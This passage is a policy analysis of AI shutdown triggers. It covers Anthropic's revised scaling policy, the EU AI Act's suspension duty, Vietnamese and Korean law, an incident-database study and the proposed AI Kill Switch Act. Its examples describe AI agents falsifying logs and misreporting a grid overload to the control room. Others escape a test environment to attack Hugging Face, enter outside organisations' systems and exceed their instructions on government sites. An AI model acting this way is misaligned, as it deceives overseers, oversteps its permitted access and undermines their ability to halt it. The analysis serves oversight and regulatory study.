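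Anthropic's promise to pause had an exception from the start. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* (2026), written for the research organisation GovAI, Williams and Freund describe how it widened. In 2023 Anthropic reserved the right to loosen its restrictions in an extreme emergency, such as when a reckless developer was about to cause a global catastrophe. The second version of the policy allowed this if another developer had passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent safeguards. Anthropic would then have to admit how dangerous AI systems had become, including its own, and press the US government to act.

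Anthropic could also rewrite the policy without outside approval. Under its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in effect since 8 July, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer propose changes, and the board approves them after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body with a role in choosing directors. The officer also decides how to interpret the policy. A change can take effect on the day the company publishes it.

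Anthropic used this power well before 2026. In October 2024 it reported that it had completed a round of tests three days after its three-month deadline, and it extended the interval to six months. Tests in one domain had not been designed to establish the safety margin the policy required, so the new version of the policy removed the fixed margin. In March 2025 the company dropped a commitment to define the tests for each safety level by the time it developed models at the level below. On 14 May 2025 it narrowed the ASL-3 security standard to exclude all sophisticated insiders, and it first applied ASL-3 that same month.

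Anthropic gave a plausible reason for each change. It had found that a three-month cycle produced rushed tests, and it disclosed the missed deadline itself. Other amendments added thresholds, but these four changes all brought the requirement closer to what the company was already doing or could manage. An outsider would struggle to tell whether the company was learning from experience or loosening its commitments.

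### What version 3.0 removed

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), which took effect on 24 February, dropped the general commitment not to train or deploy dangerous models without adequate safeguards. Anthropic kept its ASL-3 protections but moved the more demanding measures, such as security against theft by the most capable states, into a list of recommendations for the whole industry. Williams and Freund describe this as a change of baseline, from a high standard that Anthropic could lower if rivals did less to a lower one that it will raise if rivals do more or if it has a clear lead.

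The rewrite also removed a threshold that Anthropic was close to reaching. It applied to models that could fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher at the company, and crossing it would have obliged Anthropic to explain how it had dealt with the risk of a model pursuing goals of its own. On 10 February, two weeks before the rewrite, Anthropic determined that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the threshold, but added that ruling this out was getting harder and took more subjective judgement than it would like. The timing doesn't prove that Anthropic was trying to avoid the threshold, since Karnofsky had been pressing for a rewrite for about a year and the company published a report on that model's sabotage risks anyway.

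Version 3.4 promises a delay in two situations.

| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|
| It has, or is about to have, a "highly capable" model, and clear evidence that no competitor will have one soon | To delay until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead |
| It has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or about to have one, can make that argument | To delay until its own safeguards are at least as good as theirs |
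| A competitor has a clearly better safeguard that Anthropic could match at similar or lower cost | To make a significant effort to match it, without necessarily delaying |
| Any other case | To consider a pause, with no obligation |

The bar for "highly capable" is very high. The model would have to be able to replace Anthropic's entire research staff at a competitive cost, or AI would have to speed up its own development enough to double the pace of progress. Anthropic has redefined this threshold twice since February and admits that it "has proven difficult to operationalize". The company also acknowledges that it will often lack the information to tell whether one of these situations applies. Developers rarely know what their rivals have in training, so clear evidence of a lead will probably be scarce.

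None of this obliges Anthropic to withdraw a model already running. The closest provision concerns misaligned systems in high-stakes settings, meaning models with enough access and autonomy to commit serious sabotage. Anthropic promises to describe such models, and how it monitors them, in a public Risk Report every three to six months, but it doesn't promise to halt one that it catches attempting sabotage. Perez finds the same gap in the industry's September 2026 proposals to pace AI development, which don't specify how to stop a system already in operation.

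### The argument from competition

Anthropic's main argument for the change is that a pause by one company could make the world less safe. If that company stopped to build safeguards while others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful ones would lose their ability to do safety research. Anthropic concedes that this situation has not yet arisen.

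Karnofsky, who joined Anthropic in January 2025 and led the rewrite, goes further in his post *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026). He thinks some companies not far behind the leaders would see a rival's pause as an opportunity, and he rejects the view that developers would all like to slow down and only lack a way to coordinate. He also doubts that a pause would prompt governments to act, because the evidence is so unclear that the company would seem to be raising a false alarm. Anthropic applied its ASL-3 safeguards in May 2025 because it could no longer show that the risk from biological weapons was low. More than nine months later, after a large randomised trial, it still couldn't show that the risk was high.

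The factual part of this argument is believable, at least for a long pause. But the argument assumes that the world is safer with Anthropic at the front, which Anthropic is badly placed to judge. It also has no obvious limit, since there will nearly always be a less careful rival to point to. As a check, Anthropic now requires both its board and the trust to approve the Risk Report if the risk from other companies' models plays a major role in a decision to go ahead. That makes the argument harder to use quietly, but the decision stays inside the company.

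### How the pledge affected safety work

Karnofsky also argues that hard commitments distorted the work they were supposed to protect. The policy did well when its target was difficult but achievable. Making models resist attempts to extract help with weapons required many departments to cooperate, and he believes Anthropic would not have managed it without something like the policy. But staff generally understood the next level to require protection against theft by state-backed attackers, and Karnofsky saw no way to achieve that in time without pausing, possibly for years. Anthropic (2026) cites a report by the research institute RAND which found the highest grade of such security "currently not possible". Teams could try projects that were unlikely to work, or make small improvements and hope the requirement wouldn't take effect. Karnofsky also worries that the emphasis on model theft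 drew effort away from duller security work that would have protected against more kinds of attack.

Karnofsky's most useful testimony is about judging whether a model had crossed a threshold. Declaring that it had could have been extremely damaging to the company, because the policy would then have required a pause or slowdown. He felt "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems to lack relevant capabilities", and similar pressure to find that safeguards were on track. He doesn't think the company made any unreasonable calls. He had an interest in showing that the old policy was broken, but his account is still an insider's description of motivated reasoning as it happened, in a company whose own findings determined whether it had to pause or slow down.

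Anthropic's decisions seem to have depended on how burdensome compliance was. In May 2025, the evidence about biological weapons was ambiguous, and Anthropic applied the stronger safeguards as a precaution, which was manageable. When the next step threatened to stop its research, it changed the policy. The hospital with the falsified log would face the same temptation if its halt had become too burdensome.

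Anthropic dealt with the pressure by no longer requiring a pause after a bad finding. Karnofsky expects this to make its Risk Reports more honest, and he may well be right. The company could instead have kept the requirement and let someone else make the finding. It has moved slightly in that direction by having outsiders review some Risk Reports, but this review is mandatory only if the trust asks for it, or if the report covers a "highly capable" model and the public version omits important information.

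### False assurance

The critics mostly object that Anthropic gained goodwill and staff from a commitment it could cancel before having to give up much. Mowshowitz accepts that Anthropic was right to announce the change openly rather than break the promise quietly later. Oliver Habryka, another critic whom he quotes, calls the old policy unworkable and thinks Anthropic was right to abandon it. But Habryka also reports that Anthropic employees told him more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company to the mast, the image from the *Odyssey* that Elster used for precommitment. People who worried about Anthropic's part in the AI race had treated the pledge as a reason to worry less.

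When someone complained that the policy didn't make clear when Anthropic would pause, Evan Hubinger, a researcher at the company, replied that the conditions were very clear and that the critic could not have read the policy. After the rewrite, Hubinger said he had meant only that the policy stated the conditions, not that they would stay the same. The two statements are compatible, because a trigger can specify its evidence exactly and still not bind a company that is free to change it. Karnofsky accepts that Anthropic was responsible for the impression that it had bound itself, although he never regarded a voluntary pause as a main goal of such policies.

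Williams and Freund first viewed version 3.0 negatively but came to see it more favourably. They reason that Anthropic could have kept the pledge and fallen behind, kept it and used the exception, or dropped it and explained why. They prefer the open withdrawal because using the exception would have rewarded the company for arguing that its own contribution to the risk was small, even when it wasn't. They also value the Risk Reports, which cover some models used only inside the company, and the new list of public safety goals. They still have serious reservations, because Anthropic sets its own goals, grades its own progress and chooses what to redact. If Anthropic reported that a risk was unacceptable and justified deployment anyway, that would attract less attention than a pause. They also fear that some of the 11 other companies with similar frameworks will weaken their promises without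 adding any transparency.

Anthropic still paused later in 2026, after withdrawing the pledge. It did so at its own discretion, having confirmed in an April amendment that it could pause whenever it saw fit. These pauses covered the easier part of what the pledge had promised, because they were short and the company chose when to end them.

### Retroactive commitments

A more radical proposal is that developers should behave as if they had made if-then commitments years ago. In 2020, a cautious person might have written that developers must pause if an AI system appears to be deceptive or pretends to share its makers' aims. Systems have since done both, or come close, but there was no general halt. Under the proposal, developers would now pause until safety researchers agree on the right safeguards and developers have put them in place. Disputed evidence would be enough to require a pause,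 because the commitment would have covered systems that merely look dangerous.

Early thresholds may have been badly chosen. Anthropic's first policy required stronger safeguards once a model showed certain abilities to copy itself and survive on its own. In October 2024 the company turned this threshold into a checkpoint. Reaching it would prompt further evaluation and faster preparation of stronger safeguards, but would no longer automatically require those safeguards. Anthropic explained that it had wanted a threshold while it learned more about the threat, and had concluded that abilities at that level did not call for the stronger safeguards, known as ASL-3. A pause based on a 2020 guess might have been just as misplaced.

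This reply is stronger for capabilities than for deception. Anthropic could study what a self-copying model might do and decide that its original threshold was too low. Deception in a contrived test may also turn out to matter less than people feared, but someone has to show that with evidence rather than assume it because the behavior has become familiar. Retroactive commitments can't bind anyone, since nobody made them and their supporters can pick the thresholds with hindsight, but they can help check whether standards have slipped. An operator can do this properly by listing, before deployment, the actions that would alarm it and comparing that list with what it later excuses.

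### What carries over to an operator

Much of Anthropic's case does not apply to a hospital. Anthropic's thresholds concerned what a model could do, which tests measured poorly. The hospital's trigger depends on a recorded event, and it can require a halt before anyone has decided what the event means. The hospital's duty is also easier to meet, because a hospital that has maintained its fallback only has to go back to it, whereas Anthropic had promised safeguards that nobody yet knew how to build. Karnofsky says an effective commitment should be ambitious but achievable, and an operator's trigger is a better candidate by that standard than the pledge was.

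The argument from competition is weaker too. A hospital that halts its medication agent pays for extra staff and may lose some business, but its patients are not put at risk if another hospital keeps using the same agent. The hospital also doesn't give up influence over a dangerous technology. A delivery company that halts its fleet could lose customers permanently, which makes the halt more expensive but not unsafe. Armed forces are the main exception. A unit that switches off its targeting or air-defence system while the enemy's keeps running may put its own people in immediate danger, so its commanders can make Anthropic's argument more strongly.

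A shutdown trigger has the same weakness as Anthropic's pledge if the operator can rewrite it. Even an operator that has settled the evidence, the judge, the fallback and the restart condition in advance can escape the shutdown by amending the deployment plan after an attempt is caught. It can also revise the trigger earlier, as Anthropic did, when the threshold is approaching but nobody can yet accuse it of having crossed it. A ban on changes after a caught attempt would not prevent this earlier revision. Whoever accepted the system because of the trigger, such as the licensing authority or the insurer, would need a right to refuse changes from the day the system goes into service.

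## The duty to suspend a risky system in the EU AI Act

Article 26(5) of the European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, contains a stop rule that will bind many operators whether or not they would have agreed to one. It covers high-risk AI systems, a legal category that includes some medical devices and some of the software that runs power grids. An operator can't amend this rule as it could its own deployment plan, but it still makes most of the decisions about whether the rule's conditions have been met.

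In the Act, the "deployer" is the organisation that uses a system, and the "provider" is the company that supplies it under its own name. The provider may be the developer that trained the model or a software firm that built a product on it. "Operator" refers to any business in the supply chain.

### What Article 26(5) requires

Article 26 of the EU AI Act requires the operator of a high-risk system to monitor it on the basis of the provider's instructions for use. If the operator has "reason to consider" that using the system as instructed may create a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, it must inform the provider or distributor and the national market surveillance authority "without undue delay", and suspend its use of the system. If it identifies a serious incident, it must immediately inform first the provider, and then the importer or distributor and the authorities.

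The duty requires only a reason to consider that something may happen, which is well short of proof. The pharmacist's eleven false log entries would probably be enough. But the Act defines risk as the combination of how probable a harm is and how severe it would be, according to Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which reproduces the amended text. A manager who plays down the probability of harm therefore weakens the case that the duty applies.

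Grammatically, "without undue delay" applies to the duty to inform, and the duty to suspend has no time limit of its own. A court would probably still expect a prompt halt, but an operator that wanted to delay could notify everyone and then argue that it may wait for the provider's answer before switching the system off. The article also doesn't state what the operator must show before it ends the suspension.

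### The stop button and the authorities' powers

Article 26(5) depends on several other articles, which give different parties different grounds for acting.

| Article | Who acts | Ground for acting | Start date |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14(4)(e) | Provider builds in a stop function, and the operator's assigned overseer uses it | The overseer's judgement | December 2027 or August 2028 |
| 20(1) | Provider corrects, withdraws, disables or recalls the system | Reason to consider that the system breaches the Act | December 2027 or August 2028 |
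| 26(5) | Operator suspends use and notifies | Reason to consider that instructed use may create a risk | December 2027 or August 2028 |
| 73 | Provider reports to the authority | A serious incident | August 2026 |
| 79 | National authority orders correction, withdrawal or recall | A risky system that breaches the Act | August 2026 |
| 82 | National authority orders measures to remove the risk | A high-risk system that complies but is still risky | August 2026 |
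| 93(1)(c) | European Commission has a general-purpose model restricted, withdrawn or recalled | The Commission's view that this is necessary | August 2026 |

The stop function must bring the system to a halt "in a safe state", which the Act doesn't define. For a hospital's medication agent, a safe state might mean either finishing the current order or cancelling it. Perez notes that no public authority may use the stop function. An authority can act against a running system only because the Act's definition of a recall includes disabling the system's use.

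These powers are slow compared with a thirty-minute rule like OpenAI's. Under Article 79, the authority may give a business up to 15 working days to correct a system before the authority imposes restrictions. Article 73 sets reporting deadlines of at most 15 days, ten if someone has died, and two if critical infrastructure is seriously disrupted. Perez notes that the Act sets the order in which the parties inform one another but does not require anyone to confirm that the system has stopped.

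### What applies today

No operator is yet under the duty to suspend. The high-risk rules for most listed uses were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the Digital Omnibus, an amending law that came into force on 27 July, postponed them, as Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules* reports. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 26*, the duty will apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in Annex III, such as safety components in electricity supply, and from 2 August 2028 to products covered by the safety laws in Annex I, such as medical devices. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) attributes the delay to late technical standards and the slow creation of national supervisory bodies, which had made compliance more burdensome than expected.

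Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) notes that the Omnibus delays the high-risk obligations for many systems, including the stop function and the provider's corrective action. The authorities' powers have a different timetable. Perez says Article 82 applies from 2 August 2026, and Articles 73, 79 and 93 are in the same chapter and appear to apply from the same date. Authorities probably can't do much with Articles 73, 79 and 82 for now, because they will struggle to show that a system breaches requirements that don't yet bind anyone.

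Even after 2028, the duty will not cover much of the critical infrastructure where an operator might want a shutdown trigger. The Act excludes systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. It also leaves AI safety components in road vehicles largely to separate vehicle-approval laws, so Article 26 will not cover the driving software in a delivery fleet. A hospital's medication agent falls under the duty only if it meets the conditions for a high-risk medical device. The duty applies most clearly to grid operators.

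### A concealed action on the grid

Suppose that in January 2028 a transmission company uses an AI agent to decide which power stations run. One night the agent lets a line carry more than its safe limit for nine minutes, which avoids starting an expensive gas plant. It reports to the control room that the flow stayed within the limit. The next morning an engineer finds the true figure on the line's own meter. Nobody lost power. The company's own judgement comes in at seven points:

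1. Whether the agent is high-risk. Under the Omnibus, a system has a safety function only if its provider intended it to prevent or reduce danger, and a system meant solely for automation or better performance has none. The company can argue that it bought the agent to save fuel. This may fail, because the definition still includes components whose malfunction endangers people or property. If the company built the agent itself, it is also the provider and chose the intended purpose.
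2. What to monitor. The provider's instructions may not mention comparing the agent's reports with the meters, and a company that follows them exactly might never discover the false report.
3. What the false report means. It could be deception, or a display that froze for nine minutes. The company decides whether it has reason to consider that there is a risk.
4. Whether its staff followed the instructions. The duty to suspend concerns risks from instructed use. If the control room had set an unusually aggressive cost target, the company could blame the target and conclude that the article doesn't apply.
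5. What suspension involves. The company could return the whole job to its staff, or keep the agent running as an adviser while people type in what it recommends.
6. Whether this was a serious incident. For infrastructure, the Act requires a "serious and irreversible disruption", and nine minutes of hidden overload disrupted nothing. Even a blackout might not qualify if the power came back the same afternoon, unless it also caused a death or other serious harm.
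7. When to restart. Article 26(5) sets no condition, so the company may switch the agent back on once it is satisfied with its own explanation.

If the company reports the false reading, other parties can act. The provider must correct or disable the agent if it has reason to think the agent breaches the Act, though this too requires it to judge its own product. The national authority can evaluate the agent and order changes, even if it finds no breach. If the fault lies in the general-purpose model the agent is built on, the Commission can require the model's developer to restrict or withdraw it. A developer that refuses can be fined up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

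If the company decides at the third point that the display froze, probably none of this happens. The authority is unlikely to hear of nine minutes that nobody noticed. The EU's whistleblower rules cover infringements of the Act, so the engineer could report the matter, but they would have to believe there was an infringement and be willing to accuse their employer over a meter reading.

### The self-judging trigger

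Perez criticises Article 26(5) as a self-judging trigger, one that the operator applies to itself. Part of his criticism is that the duty to suspend extends to dangers that the provider's instructions fail to prevent, but the law gives the operator no independent means of finding them. A utility can't inspect the model inside its dispatch agent, so it relies heavily on the provider's account of it. An airline doesn't build its aircraft either, but it has its own engineers and flight data, and an independent investigator examines accidents.

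The order of reporting makes this worse, because the operator must tell the provider about a serious incident before it tells the authority. The company with the most to lose from a finding of deception therefore has the first chance to offer an innocent explanation. Perez proposes that the operator tell both at the same time. He would also give the operator access to the provider's testing records, and require the authority to evaluate credible evidence from an operator and issue a reasoned decision by a fixed date.

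The criticism is mostly right, but it slightly overstates the operator's freedom, because "reason to consider" can be read as an objective test. An authority that later saw the meter reading could find that the company had reason to suspend, whatever its managers believed. That possibility is some deterrent, though a weak one if the company holds the only copy of the reading.

Perez also writes that only Korean and Vietnamese law contain a risk-based trigger that doesn't depend on the regulated party, and he classes the EU authorities' powers as responses to a breach. That seems inconsistent with Article 82, which covers systems that comply with the Act but are still dangerous. A European authority can judge the risk for itself, but it has to evaluate the system first, so this power is better suited to a lasting defect than to an agent that may deceive the control room again within hours.

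### Vietnam and Korea

Vietnam's Law on Artificial Intelligence, in force since 1 March 2026, gives the state a more direct role. Under Article 12, when a serious incident occurs, developers and providers must fix, suspend or recall the system and notify the authorities. The operator must record the incident, report it promptly and help resolve it. The responsible state agency can require a suspension "when necessary", without waiting for the company to fail first. Perez considers this the most complete division of responsibility in any national law he examined.

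Article 12 still applies only after a serious incident, and an overload that harmed nobody might not count as one. Article 35 would fit the grid case better because it doesn't require an incident. It covers systems that were already running when the law took effect, and lets the authority have one suspended or shut down if it determines that the system poses a risk of serious harm. This rule is transitional. It lasts 18 months for health care, education and finance and 12 months for everything else, so for a power grid it expires at the start of March 2027.

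Korean law has provided for an emergency shutdown since 2020. Under Article 60 of the Framework Act on Intelligent Informatization, the head of any central government agency may ask a developer, provider or user of the technology to activate the shutdown if necessary to prevent imminent harm to people's lives or bodies. The recipient must comply unless it has good cause not to.

A public official therefore judges the danger, which the EU's duty to suspend does not provide for. But the power has practical weaknesses. The science minister can only recommend that companies build a shutdown function, so an agency could order a halt that nobody has prepared for. Companies could also dispute whether there is "good cause". Perez doubts that the power would work in a real emergency, because it is spread across the whole central government and no institution supports it. Korea's newer AI law, in force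 since January 2026, mentions the emergency shutdown only to fund research on implementing it.

Neither country solves the problem of a company that doesn't report what went wrong. A Korean agency that has never heard of the false flow report can't ask anyone to shut down the agent. An outside authority needs evidence that doesn't come through the company, such as readings from a meter that reports to both.

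### Seven instruments out of forty

Of the seven instruments with a binding stop requirement in Perez's survey, only the EU AI Act, Vietnam's law and the older of two Korean laws are directed at an AI system in operation. The newer Korean law, two sets of Chinese rules and a Californian law on labelling AI-generated content mostly suspend a service or its use. The Californian law, for instance, requires a provider to revoke a customer's licence within 96 hours of learning that the customer has disabled the labelling function, but the system keeps running for everyone else.

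The figure of seven in forty partly reflects how he counted. The forty include 13 American state laws on companion chatbots, all of which deal with users in distress. If these counted as one law, the proportion would be seven in 28. The survey also includes voluntary standards and company policies, which could hardly have been binding, and leaves out sector laws such as vehicle codes. One omitted Texas law requires the state to suspend, revoke, cancel or restrict an automated vehicle's authorisation if the vehicle isn't in safe condition. The survey supports the narrower claim that laws written for AI rarely require anyone to stop it. An operator in a critical sector may face stricter rules from its own regulator.

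### What the incident record shows

Perez's finding that nobody stopped the system in roughly 80% of incidents is based on the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of harms and near misses. He took 1,480 incidents from it and set aside 80 to develop his coding rules. Two language models, Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's Codex, then independently coded the other 1,400, using a summary of each incident and up to eight reports about it. He excluded 187 incidents in which AI was incidental to the harm, which left 1,213.

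In 972 of these incidents, nobody stopped the system. Of the 241 stops, only 32 came from a technical cutoff inside the system, and 76 from a decision by a company or other private body. According to the coding, a stop was available but unused in 340 of the 972 cases. In the other 632, somebody could have created a way to stop the system but had not. These cases usually lacked legal authority (506) rather than technology (126). Among incidents involving autonomous systems, technical gaps outnumbered legal ones 30 to five, though only six of the 30 involved software agents like the one on the grid.

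The two models agreed less as the questions became harder. The last column gives Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement corrected for chance, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance.

| Question | Agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Was AI central to the harm? | 91% | 0.47 |
| What, if anything, stopped the system? | 80% | 0.46 |
| Was a stop possible? | 60% | 0.32 |

Kappa tends to look low when most cases fall into one category, as they do here. But the question about whether a stop was possible is clearly the weakest of the three, and it produced the split between 340 and 632. Agreement between the models does not guarantee that their answer is right, either. Perez rechecked 24 cases on which they agreed, chosen mostly because they were difficult or serious, and changed five.

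The total also depends on the definition of "stop", which excludes withdrawals made after the harm is complete. In 2016 a security robot ran into a small child at a Californian shopping mall and continued its patrol. The mall took its robots out of service within days, roughly as a shutdown trigger would have required, yet this is one of the 972 incidents without a stop. Uber's suspension of its self-driving tests in 2018, after one of its cars had killed a pedestrian, counts as a stop. The difference may be defensible, but it shows that the 80% doesn't measure how often operators refuse to halt a system after a bad event.

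In 340 incidents, someone could have stopped a harmful system but didn't. These cases don't show whether operators explain warnings away, because the coding doesn't separate operators that saw the evidence and reinterpreted it from those that never noticed, noticed too late or didn't care. The party that could have stopped the system may not have been the operator, since regulators and courts with the power to intervene also count. Few of the incidents resemble a system being caught attempting something it shouldn't. Only 120 of the 1,213 involved autonomous systems, and only two involved a system resisting an attempt to stop or correct it.

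The count of 340 unused stops is probably too high as a measure of how often people ignore a stop they already have. The two models classified 273 of the 972 cases differently, with one labelling the stop unused and the other labelling it missing. Where no other rule settled the matter, Perez counted the stop as unused. This was the cautious choice for his purpose, because it worked against his argument that the law is what is missing, but it inflates the count.

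Many of these disputes were about operators that could have switched off their own systems but had no legal duty to do so. Coders might disagree about whether to call that stop available or missing. An operator with no shutdown trigger is in the same position, so the cases that matter most for precommitment are probably spread across both groups. To separate them, a researcher would need to know when each operator first had the evidence and what it concluded, and press reports seldom include either.

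## The AI Kill Switch Act and its definition of an incident

The *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), introduced in Congress on 23 July 2026, would require the largest AI companies to report certain incidents within 15 days and would let a government official order them to shut a system down. Ted Lieu, a Democrat from California, sponsors the bill in the House with Nathaniel Moran, a Republican from Texas. Perez calls it the first American proposal to give a public authority power over an AI system in operation. No U.S. federal law requires a company to record when it first had evidence against its own AI system.

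The bill has not become law. On 26 November it was still in the House Homeland Security Committee, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026), and Lieu wanted it passed before the current Congress ends on 3 January. Associated Press' *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) reported on 4 December that some lawmakers wanted a kill switch, but that Congress had no consensus on which AI proposals could become law. If the bill lapses in January, Lieu will have to introduce it again. He would then be in a stronger position, because House Democrats, who will control the House, have elected him caucus chair.

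### Which systems it would cover

Lieu posted a draft dated 13 July. It covers AI systems whose training used more than $100 million of computing power at market prices. A system is covered only if the company also offers it to others, for example through a hosted service, and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous calendar year.

If the revenue test applies to each model separately, the bill would not cover a model released in 2026 until 2027, because the model earned nothing in 2025. By then, the company may already be replacing it. This delay disappears if the test applies to a whole product line. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the part of the Department of Homeland Security that would run the scheme, could settle how the test applies, because the draft requires it to update the definitions of covered companies and technology every year.

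A hospital that uses an AI agent only for its own patients would have no duties under the bill because it doesn't sell the agent. Those duties would fall on the developer. A shutdown order would still stop the hospital's agent if the developer serves the model. The developer would have to tell operators as far as practicable, but only after receiving the order, so the hospital might first learn of it when its agent stops answering.

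### The four kinds of incident

The government can issue an order only after a "covered incident", which must happen "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing". Red-teaming means deliberately attacking a system to find its faults. The table shows how the four kinds of incident apply to the hospital agent that logged drug checks it had never made.

| Covered incident | Does it require harm? | Would the falsified log count? |
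|---|---|---|
| Sabotage of, or interference with, a lawful instruction to shut the system down | No | No, because nobody had told the agent to stop |
| Unintended conduct that kills at least ten people or causes at least $100 million in damage | Yes | No, because no patient was harmed |
| Concealment by the system of a capability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism | No | Probably, if the agent skipped the checks and the log counts as monitoring |
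| Loss of control, in which the system pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend | No | Possibly, if saving time had become a goal of its own |

Three of the four can therefore take effect before anyone is hurt. The first doesn't require the AI system itself to commit the sabotage, so it might also cover an employee who blocks a shutdown. The third applies only if the system conceals something, but the draft doesn't define concealment. A manager who blames a software fault would deny that the agent concealed anything.

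The draft's examples of loss of control include a system disobeying instructions in critical infrastructure or another high-stakes setting, changing its safety restrictions without permission, subverting a monitoring mechanism, and gaining access to its own weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. But the general definition concerns the system's goal, which nobody can observe directly. Read broadly, it covers almost any agent that misunderstands a task, while a narrow reading leaves out an agent that uses forbidden means to do what someone asked.

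### An order the government may give

If the Secretary of Homeland Security determines that a covered incident has occurred, the Secretary may order a proportionate response. The Secretary acts through CISA and must first consult the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence. The order can require the company to stop running the model, cut off some or all of its users, or shut it down.

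Once it receives an order, the company must preserve the model's weights and telemetry (the records a running system produces about its operation). It must also confirm that it has complied, and the department must verify this by audit, inspection or similar means. These duties would help investigators, especially if the agents have tried to alter their own records. But the duty to preserve starts only with the order, and the company has 15 days from discovering an incident just to report it. If OpenAI's alert of 27 June had revealed a covered incident, the report would have been due on 12 July, the second day of the attack on Hugging Face.

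The company has 48 hours to ask the Secretary to reconsider, but it must obey the order in the meantime. If the Secretary doesn't answer within five days, the request fails. The company also has 60 days from receiving the order to ask a federal appeals court to review it. This review process is the best-designed part of the bill, because the company can't delay the halt by offering an innocent explanation. But the draft sets no expiry date for the order and no condition for restarting, so a company that fixes the fault can't know what it would have to prove to restart.

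Defying an order can cost up to $20 million a day, and other violations up to $2 million. A company that earns $500 million a year from a system takes in about $1.4 million a day, so the higher fine would far exceed that revenue. If the system earns more than $7.3 billion a year, a complete shutdown would cost more in lost sales than the maximum fine for continuing. The department could also refer the case to the Attorney General, who could ask a court to intervene, and a very large company would probably fear that more than the fine. The draft excuses technical defects that a company corrects within 30 days of discovering them, so a company that finds its off switch does not work might have a month to repair it without penalty.

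The word "may" lets the Secretary choose not to act, even if a system openly sabotages its own shutdown. The bill moves the final decision from the company to the government, which is an improvement where the company would profit from carrying on. But the Secretary answers to the president, and the Associated Press reports that President Trump has bristled at anything that could hinder the AI industry. Another administration might be too eager to halt a company it dislikes.

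The Secretary must report to Congress after issuing an order, but not after declining to issue one. The draft also exempts the companies' non-public reports from freedom of information laws. The public might therefore never learn that an incident had occurred and that the government had chosen not to issue an order. Requiring the Secretary to give Congress reasons for declining would make it harder to excuse an incident without leaving a record.

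The company also makes the first decision about whether an event was a covered incident that it must report. The department can demand documents and testimony, but it needs some reason to ask for them. The bill would not require a hospital that found the false log entries to tell anyone.

### Whether the Hugging Face attack would count

Lieu's office claims in *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026) that the bill addresses the problems caused by the Hugging Face attack, but the bill's exclusion of tests makes this doubtful. *Just before Hugging Face breach, AI kill switch bill was introduced* (Virtualization & Cloud Review, 2026) points out that the draft predates Hugging Face's disclosure of the intrusion, so its drafters can hardly have written the exclusion with the attack in mind.

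In a statement quoted in Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026), OpenAI said the attack "occurred during an internal evaluation". ExploitGym was a structured test in any ordinary sense, so on this reading the attack is not a covered incident, however far the agents went. HotHardware's *Lawmakers Push AI Kill Switch Bill Following OpenAI Security Breach* states this without reservation, while TechRepublic's *Congress Moves on AI Kill Switch After OpenAI Security Incident* concludes only that the attack may not qualify.

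The opposite reading relies on the bill's definition of red-teaming, which is structured testing in "a controlled environment" that "simulates real-world conditions". OpenAI lost control of the environment once the agents got out, and Hugging Face's servers were real, not simulated. The draft doesn't define "other structured testing", but courts often interpret a general phrase by the specific one before it, so they might decide that any excluded test must also take place in a controlled environment.

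The same definition can support OpenAI's side. If all structured testing were controlled, the drafters would not have needed to list control as a separate requirement for red-teaming. "Other structured testing" seems to cover tests that fail one of those requirements. The exclusion probably applies based on the wording alone, although a court might give more weight to the sponsors' stated purpose. Roll Call reports that CISA would decide which incidents the bill covers, but the posted draft lets the agency redefine only the companies and the technology.

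Even under the broader reading, the bill might not have covered the research models mainly responsible for the attack, because OpenAI had not released them and the bill applies to technology that a company offers to third parties. An order could more plausibly have covered GPT-5.6 Sol, the commercial model that took part, if it met the revenue test.

### The problem of excluding tests

It makes sense to leave tests out of a shutdown trigger because testers deliberately provoke systems into deception and sabotage. If every time they succeeded could lead to a shutdown, companies would have a reason to test less, or to design tests that find nothing. The misbehaviour that testers provoke could also overwhelm an automatic trigger.

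But companies are most likely to catch a system misbehaving during tests, because they watch it more closely then than in ordinary use. The 2026 break-ins by OpenAI's and Anthropic's models began in tests. A broad exclusion for tests is also easy to exploit. A hospital could call its agent's first year on the wards a structured pilot, with a written plan and monthly measurements, and claim that nothing in that year counts as an incident.

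A narrower exclusion could depend on the test's purpose. California's and New York's reporting laws exclude a model's deception only in "an evaluation designed to elicit this behavior". ExploitGym was meant to elicit hacking, so this exclusion would not have covered false entries in the agents' records. According to *Congress moves at tech pace*, a LessWrong post by a non-lawyer, the rival FRONTIER Act in Congress has a similarly narrow exclusion for deception. The act's separate category for loss of control requires no harm, and the post interprets it as covering any model that breaks out of its testing sandbox.

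Another way is to exclude only conduct that stays inside the test environment. An intrusion into a real hospital's systems would then count as an incident, whatever the test was for. This definition would cover both the Hugging Face attack and Claude's entries into three organisations' systems. It would also produce false alarms when testers connect a system to the internet by mistake, but those tests need to stop anyway.

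### Agents on government websites

OpenAI reported nothing close to ten deaths or $100 million in damage when its agents exceeded their instructions on US government websites, so loss of control is the most plausible category for that episode.

This could count as an incident because the agents acted against their instructions, which is one of the draft's examples of loss of control in a high-stakes setting. If the website is a portal for Medicare, the federal health insurance programme mainly for older people, the department could argue that it is part of critical infrastructure. The department could also argue that an agent on a live government site is not in a structured test, even if it is there as part of its training.

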